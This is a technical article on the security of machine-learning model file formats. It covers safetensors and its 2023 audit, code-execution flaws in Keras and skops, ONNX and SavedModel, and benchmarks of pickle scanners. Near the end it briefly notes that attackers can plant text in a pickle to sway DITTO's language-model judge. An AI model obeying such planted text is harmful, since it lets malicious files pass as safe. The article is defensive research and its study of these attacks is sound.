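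Analysing the source code is the larger practical obstacle. Python lets a program add attributes to an object at any time and doesn't require programmers to declare their types, so PickleBall sometimes has to guess what a model contains. It also inherits limitations from Joern, the code-analysis tool it relies on. The researchers had to edit the source of five of the 16 libraries by hand, changing roughly 10 to 100 lines in each, before PickleBall could analyse them. PyTorch was too complex to analyse fully, partly because much of it is written in C, so they used the restricted unpickler's allowlist for that part.

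## What did safetensors fix?

A safetensors file cannot call functions, so nobody has to decide which ones to allow. It contains named arrays of numbers and a short description of each. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle for model weights. In April 2026, the company moved the project under the Linux Foundation, as announced in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026).

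Safetensors makes the weights file safe to open, but the model's code and settings still come from outside that file, and a program may still open a pickle file in the same folder.

### A 72-byte file

The specification, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, divides a file into three parts:

1. Eight bytes that give the length of the header.
2. The header, a piece of JSON text that describes the tensors.
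3. The numbers, one tensor after another.

For each tensor, the header lists a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets. The offsets mark where the tensor's bytes begin and end, counted from the start of the file's third part. An optional `__metadata__` entry can hold other information, but only as strings.

Take a file with one tensor, `w`, that contains the 32-bit numbers 1.0 and 2.0. Written without spaces, its header is:

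```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}
```

This is 54 characters long, at one byte each. The two numbers take four bytes each, so the file needs 8 + 54 + 8 = 70 bytes. The library's source code, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs*, shows that it also pads the header with spaces to a multiple of eight bytes, so that the numbers line up in memory and a program can use them where they are. Here that adds two bytes:

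| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 56 bytes long (38 in hexadecimal, lowest byte first) |
| 8–61 | `{"w":{"dtype":` and so on | The header |
| 62–63 | `20 20` | Two spaces |
| 64–67 | `00 00 80 3f` | 1.0 |
| 68–71 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |

Before returning any numbers, the library checks the header against the file. Two 32-bit numbers need eight bytes, which matches the offsets 0 and 8. The 8-byte length field, 56-byte header and 8 bytes of data add up to the file's length of 72 bytes. If someone changed the shape to `[3]`, the tensor would need 12 bytes, and the library would reject the file. PyTorch's restricted unpickler had no similar size check until version 2.10, and that omission was one of the two causes of its memory-corruption flaw.

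### Size, gaps and overlaps

The library rejects any header longer than 100,000,000 bytes, and it checks the length before parsing the JSON. Otherwise, an enormous header alone could make a program run out of memory, according to PyTorch's project page *Safetensors*.

Other parsers may not have the same limit, because the specification lists it among the format's benefits, not its rules. The independent parser *anamnesis 0.4.6* sets its own limit of 100 MiB, about 5% higher, and according to a comment in its source, the specification has no maximum. The same comment puts the header for 100,000 tensors at well under 1 MiB, but the entry for `w` alone takes 52 bytes, so 100,000 entries would need more than 5 MB. Either limit still leaves plenty of room for real models.

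Each tensor must begin where the previous one ends, and the last must end where the file does. This rules out gaps and overlaps.

A gap in a safetensors file could hide a second file. Some formats, such as ZIP, tolerate other data in front of them, so someone could make a polyglot, a single file that is valid in two formats. One program would load the safetensors model and another would load the hidden file.

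Overlapping tensors would let a small file use a huge amount of memory. If a header could list the same 1 GB of numbers under a thousand names, a program that loaded every tensor separately would need 1 TB. A safetensors test checks that the library rejects a file in which ten tensors all refer to the same 16 bytes. Without overlaps, the tensors can't take up more memory than the file itself.

These rules cover only where the bytes are. The library doesn't check the numbers, so a file can contain infinities or weights to which someone has added noise.

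Hugging Face's library also doesn't enforce the specification's requirement that the header begin with `{`. The check is commented out in the source, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0, although the same file already mentions version 0.6.0. The library would therefore load a header that starts with a space, while a parser that followed the specification would reject it.

### No call instead of a filtered call

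The safetensors library never imports a module or looks up a function because of something in the file. It converts the file's JSON header into a fixed structure. The number type must be one of 20 listed names, such as `F32`. The shape and offsets must be whole numbers, and the metadata must be strings. If a tensor is named `builtins.print`, the library stores that text as the tensor's label. If `builtins.print` appears in place of the number type, the library reports an error.

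A pickle can contain instructions to import and call functions. PyTorch's restricted unpickler checks each imported name against an allowlist, so its protection depends on what is on the list, and a user whose model won't load can extend the list or turn the restriction off. Safetensors has no equivalent setting because its files contain no calls to permit.

Hugging Face's comparison of formats counts the ability to save custom code as an advantage, under the name "flexibility". Safetensors deliberately gives it up.

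A format that contains no function calls can still have a faulty parser, but safetensors reduces that risk by using a small library written in Rust. Hugging Face put the library at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, a general scientific format that Keras used for its models. The main source file has since grown to nearly 900 lines without its tests, but one person can still read all of it. Rust stops the program when code reaches past the end of an array, whereas C would continue into the adjacent memory.

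People had reasons besides security to switch to safetensors. Because the header comes first, a program can find one tensor without reading the rest of the file. According to the specification, this cut the time to load BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight GPUs from ten minutes to 45 seconds. Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* describes how a website can list a model's tensors by downloading only the header, which would be 64 bytes for the file above. A pickle has no such header, so a tool has to work through its instructions to list its tensors.

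### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face commissioned an outside audit of the library together with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open language models, and Stability AI, which makes image generators. They hired the security company Trail of Bits, where two consultants spent a week on the code in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, reported ten findings, none of high severity:

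| Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| The library didn't compare the offsets with the file's length | Medium | Added the check |
| Calculations of a tensor's size could overflow | Medium | Added checks |
| The project had few tests with malicious files | Medium | Added tests |
| The library didn't check requests for part of a tensor against its shape | Low | Added the check |
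| Parsers could interpret the same JSON differently | Low | Improved the documentation |
| The project didn't fix the versions of its Python dependencies | Low | Fixed them |
| The script that converts PyTorch files could run code | Undetermined | Added a warning and a request for confirmation |
| The library accepted empty tensors | Informational | Rejected them, then reversed the change because PyTorch creates such tensors |
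| Saving could crash if the library failed to write the header as JSON | Informational | Removed the cause |
| The library didn't check for infinities and invalid numbers | Informational | Documented this |

The missing length check meant that anyone could append a second file to a safetensors file. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their report a polyglot, a file that is valid in more than one format. The PDF is also a ZIP archive containing four safetensors polyglots. A team could test the safetensors model in such a file and then deploy a program that loads the other model.

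The overflow is a common mistake in parsers. The library multiplies a tensor's dimensions to find its size, but a 64-bit integer can only hold values up to about 18 quintillion. A larger product wraps round, possibly to a small number that matches the offsets. In the auditors' scenario, the program then crashes when it tries to use the tensor, which can stop a server but doesn't give the file's author control of it.

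EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported no critical flaw "leading to arbitrary code execution". That is fair for the format and the library that reads it, but it leaves out the conversion script, which the auditors described as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution. The script opened the original PyTorch file with `torch.load` and didn't set `weights_only`, so a malicious pickle would run its code on the machine doing the conversion. The auditors couldn't rate the severity because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on its own servers. On PyTorch 2.6 or later, the same call would use the restricted unpickler by default.

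Dahlgren and colleagues count nine of the ten findings as resolved, but for three of those, Hugging Face changed the documentation or added a warning without changing the behaviour. For instance, parsers can still give different results when a header lists the same tensor name twice. Python's JSON parser keeps the last entry, while a popular Go parser keeps the first, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. The specification now forbids duplicate names, but with the note that "Not all parsers may respect this."

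Hugging Face also didn't adopt the auditors' more ambitious suggestions, which were to start the format with a fixed signature and a version number, and eventually to replace JSON with a binary header. The current specification still begins with the header's length, followed by JSON. This allows a narrower class of polyglots, in which the bytes of the length are also another format's signature. The limit on header size blocks many of these, since most signatures would be far too large when read as a length.

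The audit covers one version of the code from March 2023. Since then the library has added four-bit and six-bit number types, along with new code that calculates sizes in bits instead of bytes. The audit is therefore better evidence about the design, which has hardly changed, than about the current code.

### What the format leaves out

Safetensors can't store everything that a PyTorch checkpoint can:

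| Part of a checkpoint | Can safetensors hold it? | Where it comes from otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | – |
| The model's code | No | An installed library, or remote code |
| Model settings | Only as strings in the metadata | Usually `config.json` |
| The optimizer's running averages | Yes, as tensors | A separate training file |
| Learning rate, epoch and similar values | As one-number tensors or strings | A separate training file |
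| Other Python objects | No | The program rebuilds them, or loads a pickle |

Safe weights therefore don't protect a user who turns on `trust_remote_code`, or whose program passes settings from the metadata to Hydra, as FlexTok did.

Safetensors also loses the connection between tensors that share memory. If one tensor holds the numbers 1 to 9 and a second consists of every other number in the first, PyTorch stores only the nine numbers. Safetensors would store nine for the first tensor and another five for the second, because it requires each tensor's data to be contiguous and doesn't allow overlaps. After loading, changing one tensor would no longer affect the other unless the program linked them again.

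Most of a training checkpoint's bytes are arrays, which safetensors can hold. But PyTorch keeps an optimizer's state in nested tables that mix tensors with ordinary numbers and text, while a safetensors file has one flat list of named tensors. To use safetensors, a training program has to flatten the state when it saves and rebuild it when it resumes, whereas pickling the state takes a single line of code. This helps explain why Kellas and colleagues found pickled training settings beside the weights of models whose original developers had used only safetensors.

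In 2023 EleutherAI reported that the safetensors developers were considering more features for training large language models. The plans Hugging Face published in 2026 include loading tensors straight onto a GPU, letting each machine load only its part of a model, and supporting more compact number types. The plans don't mention optimizer state. The developers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch itself may use safetensors to save models. For now, a cluster whose weights are all in safetensors may still unpickle a file every time a job resumes.

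### When a repository holds both formats

Transformers loads a repository's safetensors files if there are any, according to Hugging Face's guide to loading models. It splits models larger than 50 GB into several files, each with its own header, and adds a JSON index that lists which file holds each tensor.

A user can change the preference with the `use_safetensors` argument, whose default is `None`:

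| `use_safetensors` | Repository with both formats | Repository with only a pickle |
|---|---|---|
| `None` | Loads safetensors | Loads the pickle |
| `True` | Loads safetensors | Fails |
| `False` | Loads the pickle | Loads the pickle |

By default, the repository's contents determine the format, so anyone who can change the repository can make Transformers load a pickle by deleting the safetensors files. A team that expects safetensors can set `use_safetensors` to `True` and get an error instead.

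Transformers also has a second defence against malicious pickles. Hugging Face lists `weights_only=True` as a default, so if Transformers does load a pickle, it uses PyTorch's restricted unpickler unless the user has turned that off.

Neither default helps a program that doesn't use Transformers to load the file. An old script may download `pytorch_model.bin` by name and pass it to `torch.load`, even though `model.safetensors` is in the same repository. Some libraries also prefer safetensors only if the user has installed the package that reads it. Transformers worked this way until 2023, when Hugging Face made the package a required dependency. Diffusers, the company's library for image generators, had the same condition. On a machine without the package, the same line of code would load the pickle, and the user might not notice.

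Sometimes the safe copy exists but isn't on the main branch. Hugging Face has a service that converts a model on its site and opens a pull request with the result. Until the model's owner accepts it, people who download the model normally still get the pickle. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* shows how to load the converted weights before then, by setting `revision` to the pull request's name and `use_safetensors=True`.

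The documentation recommends that users rely on this conversion service instead of converting files on their own computers, because any malicious code then goes to the site, which has a scanner. The service still has to open the pickle, however, and the auditors' scenario for the conversion script was an attack on Hugging Face's servers through such a file.

Recent versions of Transformers no longer save weights as pickles. Version 4 had an option, `safe_serialization`, that let people save a model in the old format. *The Breaking Change* (alm0stsurely, 2026) explains that version 5 doesn't accept it. This broke the export function of LlamaFactory, a fine-tuning toolkit, which always passed the option. The fix passes it only to older versions of Transformers, so LlamaFactory's setting for the old format has no effect with version 5. The change doesn't affect pickles that people have already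 published.

### GGUF

GGUF, the format that llama.cpp and similar programs use to run models on personal computers, also consists of typed data. It begins with a signature and a version number, which the auditors had wanted for safetensors. The rest of the file contains metadata, a description of each tensor, and the weights, in that order. The metadata can hold strings, numbers, lists and true-or-false values, so a single file can carry the settings and the tokenizer's vocabulary along with the weights. The program that loads the file supplies the code for each kind of model, and the only program in the file itself is the chat template.

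GGUF parsers have had more serious flaws than those the auditors found in safetensors. In early 2024, Cisco's Talos security team disclosed several in llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++. In one, CVE-2024-21836, the parser calculated how much memory to reserve by multiplying the number of tensors stated in the file by the size of one tensor's description, without checking for overflow. If the file gave an enormous number, the result could wrap round to a small one, and the parser would then write past the end of the reserved memory. The safetensors library had the same mistake in its arithmetic, but there it led to a crash, whereas in llama.cpp an attacker could potentially use a malicious file to run code.

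## Can a format that stores a whole model be safe to load?

A whole-model format can be fairly safe to load if its files can only combine operations from a fixed list, as in ONNX. Keras and skops allow more, since their files name Python classes, and the loader checks those names before using them. In 2025, researchers found six ways around the two libraries' protections.

Safetensors can leave functions out because the user's own program builds the model. A whole-model file has to specify which operations to construct and how to connect them. Like Hydra's developers, the developers of its loader must therefore choose between accepting any name in the file and accepting only names on an approved list, which means refusing models that need others.

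### Python classes in a JSON file

Keras is a library for building neural networks out of layers. It saves a model as a `.keras` file, a ZIP archive that contains a `config.json`, the weights in HDF5 format and a small metadata file, according to Keras' *serialization and saving*. The archive also holds the optimizer's state, so a user can resume training from it.

In simplified form, `config.json` describes a layer with five outputs like this:

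```json
{
  "module": "keras.layers",
  "class_name": "Dense",
  "config": {"units": 5}
}
```

Keras imports the module, finds the class `Dense` and creates a layer with the settings under `config`, much as Hydra does with a `_target_`.

Some models need a calculation that no existing layer performs. Keras' Lambda layer lets a developer add arbitrary Python code to a model and save the two together, as CERT/CC explains. Keras can save that code as bytecode, the compiled form that Python's interpreter runs, so a saved Lambda layer can contain new code as well as refer to existing functions. Since version 2.13, Keras has had a `safe_mode` option that blocks the loading of such code. Keras' *Whole model saving & loading* lists the default as `True`.

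The skops library saves scikit-learn models without pickle. Its files contain a `schema.json` with entries like this one, for an object that rescales data to a fixed range:

```json
{
  "__module__": "sklearn.preprocessing._data",
  "__class__": "MinMaxScaler",
  "__loader__": "ObjectNode"
}
```

`__loader__` selects the part of skops that rebuilds this kind of object. skops has an allowlist of types that the user can extend. In an example from the skops documentation, a saved XGBoost classifier contains three types that aren't on the list, including `xgboost.core.Booster`. The function `get_untrusted_types` reports them, and the user passes the acceptable ones to `load`.

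PyTorch users face the same decision when they extend its allowlist. Users can't tell from the name `xgboost.core.Booster` what the class does when skops rebuilds it, and skops's developers don't audit the other libraries they support. The developers warn users against approving every reported type automatically, but their first example passes the whole list back to `load`. Before version 0.10, users could skip the review with `trusted=True`, and skops's tool for updating files used that setting.

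skops can't save a custom Python function at all. This excludes some legitimate models, but it also means that skops has no equivalent of the Lambda layer's bytecode.

### What the checks missed

Digregorio and colleagues reviewed five frameworks (PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five model hubs. Only Keras and skops, which scikit-learn users rely on, combined a whole-model format with documentation that presented it as secure. The researchers read the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws that let a file run code on loading:

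| Library | CVE | What the protection missed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | `config.json` could name functions from outside Keras | Version 3.9 permits only listed modules, mostly Keras's own |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Keras itself contains functions that are dangerous in a model file, including one that turns safe mode off | Version 3.11.0 accepts only classes meant for saved models and blocks several internal functions |
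| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | `safe_mode=True` had no effect on older HDF5 files | Version 3.11.3 applies safe mode to them |
| skops | CVE-2025-54413 | skops checked an object's stated type but not which of its attributes the file used | Version 0.12.0 compares the stated type with the real object and shows the attribute to the user |
| skops | CVE-2025-54412 | skops checked a module name that the loader then ignored | Version 0.12.0 requires the name of the module that the loader uses |
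| skops | CVE-2025-54886 | A function for writing model descriptions loaded any file that wasn't a ZIP archive with joblib | Version 0.13.0 requires the user to permit pickle |

The second Keras flaw bypassed the fix for the first. Keras's developers had responded to CVE-2025-1550 by trusting their own package, but a large package contains functions that download files or change settings, which are dangerous when a stranger's file can call them. A Hydra allowlist that covers a whole package can have the same weakness.

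In two of the skops flaws, the check and the loader relied on different parts of the file. A user who reviewed the reported types could have approved a harmless scikit-learn name, and skops would then have called a function from Python's `operator` module. According to the skops changelog, version 0.6 added support for many of that module's functions so that more models could be saved.

Attackers could exploit the HDF5 and joblib flaws without any clever technique, because both older formats let a file run code. The user only had to load a file in one of those formats through a function that seemed to offer the new format's protection.

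Nobody had reported a CVE for the `.keras` format before this study. That was poor evidence of safety, because Keras's developers had fixed a related problem in January 2025 without publishing an advisory. Keras had been loading one type of weights file with NumPy's `allow_pickle` option turned on.

### Google and Keras disagree about safe mode

Digregorio and colleagues reported the HDF5 flaw to Google's open-source security team, which handles reports for Keras. The team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)" and wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". It had changed its mind because of the earlier flaw that let a file turn safe mode off. The team argued that a truly safe mode wasn't possible in Python because "models are code".

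Google's team added that it didn't speak for Keras's developers, who accepted the report. According to OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), the finder had suggested that Keras report an error when someone combined `safe_mode=True` with an HDF5 file. The developers instead extended the protection to those files. Keras's current documentation still describes the option as applying only to the newer format.

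The two responses are compatible. Safe mode blocks an ordinary malicious Lambda layer, which is worth doing for old files too, but someone who studies Keras's code may find a way around it. Events since then support Google's caution. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and eleven for 2026, leaving out duplicates. Some of the increase probably reflects greater attention from researchers, and several of the flaws have nothing to do with safe mode, but others show how hard it is to cover every route:

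- **A layer that loads another format.** Keras's `TFSMLayer` wraps a model in TensorFlow's SavedModel format. In version 3.13.0, a `.keras` file could use it to load an attacker's SavedModel even with safe mode on, and the attacker's code ran when someone used the model (OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026)). The release notes for Keras 3.13.2 say that safe mode now refuses this layer.
- **A setting with three values.** Outside `load_model`, safe mode can be unset, which is neither on nor off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* explains that version 3.14.0 treated "unset" as "off" for Lambda layers, so other functions that rebuild layers could run a file's bytecode.
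- **A pickle inside a layer's settings.** Another layer wraps a PyTorch model. According to OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026), version 3.15.0 could load its data with `weights_only=False` when safe mode was unset.

Safe mode also doesn't cover the way Keras reads weights. HDF5 files can refer to data in other files, and GitLab lists several flaws in which a malicious model made Keras read local files this way. HDF5 also compresses arrays, so a valid file can be tiny but contain a huge array. In one advisory, a file of a few hundred kilobytes declares an array of 50,000,000 × 50,000,000 numbers, which would take 10 petabytes of memory at four bytes each. The safetensors library rejects files whose size doesn't match the declared shape.

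### How safe users feel

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, of whom 53 had loaded or shared models. Most of the 53 worked in machine learning, and nine specialised in security. They read four short scripts, two using Keras and two using PyTorch, and rated how comfortable they would be loading a shared model with each. Within each pair, the main difference was whether the protective setting was on:

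| Setting | Mean comfort when off (out of 10) | Mean comfort when on | Worried about code execution when off | Worried when on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant. Eight people still worried about code execution with safe mode on, and four of them were security specialists. So only four of the other 44 respondents had this concern, although Google's security team doesn't consider safe mode reliable enough to prevent code execution.

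The names may explain part of the difference between the two settings, since "safe mode" suggests more protection than "weights only". But the PyTorch script also came with a note that the user would have to supply the model's code separately, perhaps by importing shared code. This adds a real risk, so respondents had good reason to be less reassured.

The survey is small, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and direct contact, so its averages may not apply to practitioners in general. They hid the survey's security focus to avoid influencing the answers, but showing the same person two nearly identical scripts draws attention to the one setting that changed, which could exaggerate its effect. Participants also rated scripts instead of loading files, so the results don't show whether a reassuring name makes people take more risks. Some increase in comfort is reasonable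 because both settings block common attacks.

### ONNX

Loading a model need not be like running untrusted code, and ONNX is the best example of this. An ONNX file describes a model as a graph in which each node applies an operator, such as matrix multiplication, to the results of earlier nodes. The file names the operators, and the program that runs the model supplies the code for them.

ONNX models are still programs. ONNX's *Introduction to the IR*, a guide to a Python tool for handling ONNX graphs, describes functions defined within a model and control-flow operators, which contain smaller graphs. ONNX can therefore express loops and conditions. But a function in a model is a combination of other operators, and the standard operators calculate with tensors and don't start programs or look up Python functions by name.

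A publisher can't add a basic operator to ONNX just by naming it in a file. The ONNX contributor guide requires a public proposal and a review by the group responsible for operators. If an operator is only for a private model, its developers have to implement it as a custom operator, whose code comes from an external library that the user also has to trust.

The list of operators also grows. ONNX's *API Reference* gives the current version of the operator set as 28 and says the number rises when the developers add, remove or change an operator. Each new operator could contain a bug, but reviewers at least have a chance to keep operators that access anything outside the model out of the standard.

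A fixed list of operators doesn't protect against mistakes elsewhere in the loader. ONNX can keep large tensors in separate files, and the model file gives their locations. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) describes how a symbolic link, a file that points to another file, could make the ONNX library read data from outside the model's folder. OSV's *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) describes a similar problem with hard links, which give one file several names and look like ordinary files. The developers fixed both in version 1.21.0. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tract-Onnx package*, tract, an independent ONNX program, also read from whatever location the model gave.

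These flaws disclose files without running code. The stolen data ends up in the model's tensors, so an attacker must also be able to see the tensors or the model's answers. That makes the flaws more serious for a public service than for someone who runs the model privately.

### SavedModel

TensorFlow's SavedModel format also stores a graph of operators, but some TensorFlow operators act outside the model. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 301*, a page about threats in model files, gives `ReadFile` and `WriteFile` as examples. Such operators have legitimate uses, since a model can include the steps that read and prepare its data.

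*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested a detection tool on four malicious TensorFlow models from earlier work by Zhu and colleagues. One reads a private file and sends it to a remote server. Another writes a Python file that is loaded in place of a widely used library the next time a program imports that library. Zhu and colleagues built these attacks from TensorFlow's ordinary functions, without exploiting a bug in the loader.

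"Safe to load" is too narrow a standard for a format that stores a whole model, because the harmful operations run during inference, when someone uses the model to produce an answer. A test that only loads the file would miss them, as it can miss harmful operations in remote code.

TensorFlow's security policy says that using an untrusted model is "equivalent to running untrusted code" and recommends a sandbox. Under this policy, the developers don't treat harm from an untrusted model as a vulnerability in TensorFlow, so a malicious SavedModel that uses only the intended operators would not normally lead to a CVE, just as a pickle that calls `print` doesn't.

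### What a format can express

Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a format can express, the riskier it is, whether its files contain JSON or pickle. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, supports this. Its JSON format can be simple because the library already contains the code for every model it produces. The file describes the trees and does not need to name a Python class.

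| Format | What the file's author can choose | Intended access outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost's JSON | The contents of the trees | None |
| ONNX with standard operators | A graph of operators from the standard | Data files in the model's folder |
| skops | Objects of listed types and any types the user approves | Depends on those types |
| `.keras` with safe mode | Layers and other classes meant for saved models | Depends on the layer |
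| SavedModel | A graph of TensorFlow operators | Files and the network |
| Pickle with an ordinary unpickler | Any callable that Python can import | Anything the process can access |

A format's safety depends more on whether its operations can access files, programs and the network than on how complicated its calculations can be. ONNX can describe more complicated calculations than pickle's instructions can, yet an ONNX file is much safer to open. A loop that multiplies matrices may waste time or memory, but a single call to the wrong function can steal a password.

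"Models are code" is therefore loosely true of all these formats, but it is a poor guide to their relative risk. It describes SavedModel and pickle well. An ONNX model is also a program, but its language has no standard instruction for opening a network connection, so the remaining danger comes mainly from bugs and custom operators.

The safer formats don't meet every user's needs. Scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the most secure way to save a model, but recommend it only for inference. XGBoost's JSON format doesn't keep all the training settings, and its documentation recommends pickle to people who need them. A team may therefore use a restricted format to serve its models and still load pickles to train them.

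A file that contains only values, with no code or function names, can still be dangerous if a program uses those values carelessly. TensorFlow's policy gives the example of a program that builds a file path from a string in a checkpoint. Anyone who changes that string can make the program read or overwrite a different file.

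## What can an operator do with files that must be loaded anyway?

A cluster operator can scan a risky file for signs of attack, check who published it and whether anyone has changed it, or open it in isolation and keep only the weights. Only the last option removes the code. Scans are often wrong, and signing a pickle doesn't restrict which functions it can call.

These measures are for whatever remains after the operator has chosen safetensors where possible and set an environment variable that forces PyTorch to use its restricted unpickler.

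### Scanners that judge by name

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without executing them, collects the names of the functions and classes the file would import, and checks them against a list. According to Qin and colleagues, ModelScan mainly uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines the two.

PickleScan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, includes an example in which the scanner prints `global import '__builtin__ eval' FOUND` for a model called `totally-harmless-model`. The user learns that the pickle imports `eval`, but not what text `eval` would run. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that the site's own check is "not 100% foolproof" and that the company doesn't audit Python packages for safety.

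An allowlist scanner needs a rule for which imports to allow. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes Fickling's rule, under which an import is safe only if it can't run code, read or set an object's attributes, get hold of other Python objects, or start another round of unpickling. Python's `getattr` fails this test because it reads attributes, although many harmless YOLO models need it. Trail of Bits built the list by inspecting the imports of 3,000 pickles from Hugging Face's most popular repositories.

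In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones, but Qin and colleagues found that it flagged 99.5% of safe files. The two groups probably tested different modes. PyPI's *Fickling* describes a protection for machine-learning programs, whose allowlist includes imports from common libraries, and a separate general check for malicious pickles. Qin and colleagues describe an allowlist with only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`, which would reject nearly any PyTorch checkpoint. An operator should therefore test a scanner on known good models, in the mode the cluster will use, before relying on it.

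### DITTO's benchmark

Qin and colleagues tested the three scanners and their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Files scanned, of 1,051 | Benign files flagged | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
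| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

F1 combines the share of a scanner's warnings that are correct with the share of malicious files it catches, and a perfect scanner scores 1. The percentages and F1 scores cover only the files each scanner managed to scan. ModelScan missed seven malicious files, or 8.4% of those it scanned, so it scanned only about 83 of the 92. It caught about 76, or 83% of the full set.

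DITTO looks at what a pickle does with a function as well as at the function's name:

1. The framework's own loader opens the file and finds the pickles in it, so DITTO gets the same ones that a user's program would load.
2. DITTO intercepts each pickle before it runs. It works through the routine instructions itself and records the risky imports, calls and alterations without performing them.
3. It discards the records that have nothing to do with a suspicious function. This shortens the text by 89% on average.
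4. A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the rest and judges whether the pickle is rebuilding a model or doing something else.

For example, a YOLO11 model uses `getattr` to fetch a method of its detection layer, and a weather model from the European forecasting centre ECMWF uses `functools.partial` to prepare some of its layers. All three older scanners flag both models, but DITTO passes them.

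DITTO's accuracy depends on which language model it uses. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it classified all 1,051 files correctly, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious ones. DeepSeek produced 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of them it described the pickle's behaviour as harmless and then returned the verdict "likely malicious". An attacker can also write text into a pickle to influence the language model. Qin and colleagues report one such test, which DITTO passed, but one test is little evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can keep trying.

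The benchmark's benign files aren't typical. They include 706 that Hugging Face had either labelled unsafe or not successfully scanned. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of these 706 (25%), including all 21 labelled unsafe. The other 253 benign files came from the PickleBall study, which had chosen libraries that save their own classes. PickleScan might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary state dicts.

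Even so, false alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare. Suppose an operator scans 10,000 pickle files, one of which is malicious. At the benchmark's rates, both scanners would flag the malicious file, but PickleScan would also flag about 2,870 harmless ones and DITTO about 70. Someone has to review each flagged file, and reviewers who keep finding nothing tend to start approving files without looking.

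Attackers who study a scanner can find ways past it, and ordinary bugs can weaken it too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) describes a flaw that made Fickling's allowlist check ineffective before version 0.1.12.

### Files without a verdict

A scanner can have a perfect F1 score and still be unable to judge half the files. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, demonstrated this in August 2026 with 135 small families of synthetic pickle and PyTorch files, 70 of them malicious. They tested ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, a scanner from the company Promptfoo that also handles Keras and ONNX files:

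| Scanner | Families with a verdict | Malicious families flagged | Benign families flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 67 of 135 | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 |
| ModelAudit | 135 of 135 | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 |
| Fickling | 110 of 135 | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 |

Adding other scanners to ModelAudit caught no more attacks and removed no false alarms. All of ModelScan's verdicts were correct, but it gave none on 48 malicious families. ModelAudit and Fickling flagged all 48, though they would have flagged nearly anything. Fickling flagged every family on which it gave a verdict, and ModelAudit flagged 130 of 135.

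Lan and colleagues point out that a warning about a harmless file can still be useful, since the file may contain instructions that a cautious operator wants to ban anyway. Such an operator has a policy against most pickles, and a restricted unpickler enforces that policy more directly than a warning does.

A scan can also fail because the scanner and the loader read the same file differently. All the public scanners that Applegate and Kellas know of read a pickle's instructions with Python's `pickletools`. They found four serious differences, and in each one `pickletools` stopped with an error on a pickle that an unpickler would load. Python's developers have fixed three of the four, but a scanner benefits only if it runs on a fixed version of Python.

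There are probably more differences to find. The testing program PickleFuzzer found 13 in a week-long run, all in the first six minutes, and a shorter run with larger files found one more. A researcher who spent about 60 hours reading the code found four that the program had missed.

An operator should reject a file if the scan fails or skips it. Protect AI's *ModelScan* returns a different exit code for each outcome: 0 if it finds nothing, 1 if it finds a problem, 2 if the scan fails and 3 if it doesn't support any of the files. A script that blocks only on 1 would let through files that ModelScan failed to scan or doesn't support. ModelScan can also list the files it skipped, which is useful for a folder that mixes formats.

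Protect AI recommends scanning a model before first use, after training and before deployment. Someone could still replace the file between the last scan and the load. To detect this, the operator can record the file's hash when scanning it and check that the hash still matches before loading.

### What "Safe" means on a hub

Hugging Face combines the results of several scanners into one label, using the most severe result. Digregorio and colleagues tested this by uploading malicious files, with the company's permission, several weeks after the flaws that the files used had become public. Two of the files were in skops format, and the results for both were the same:

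| Scanner | Result |
|---|---|
| PickleScan | "not a pickle" |
| ClamAV | "No issue" |
| Protect AI | "No issue" |
| JFrog | "not a model" |
| Hugging Face's final label | "Safe" |

None of the scanners supported skops, so the label meant only that none of them had flagged a problem. The lack of support is more surprising because Hugging Face itself had introduced skops as a safer way to share scikit-learn models.

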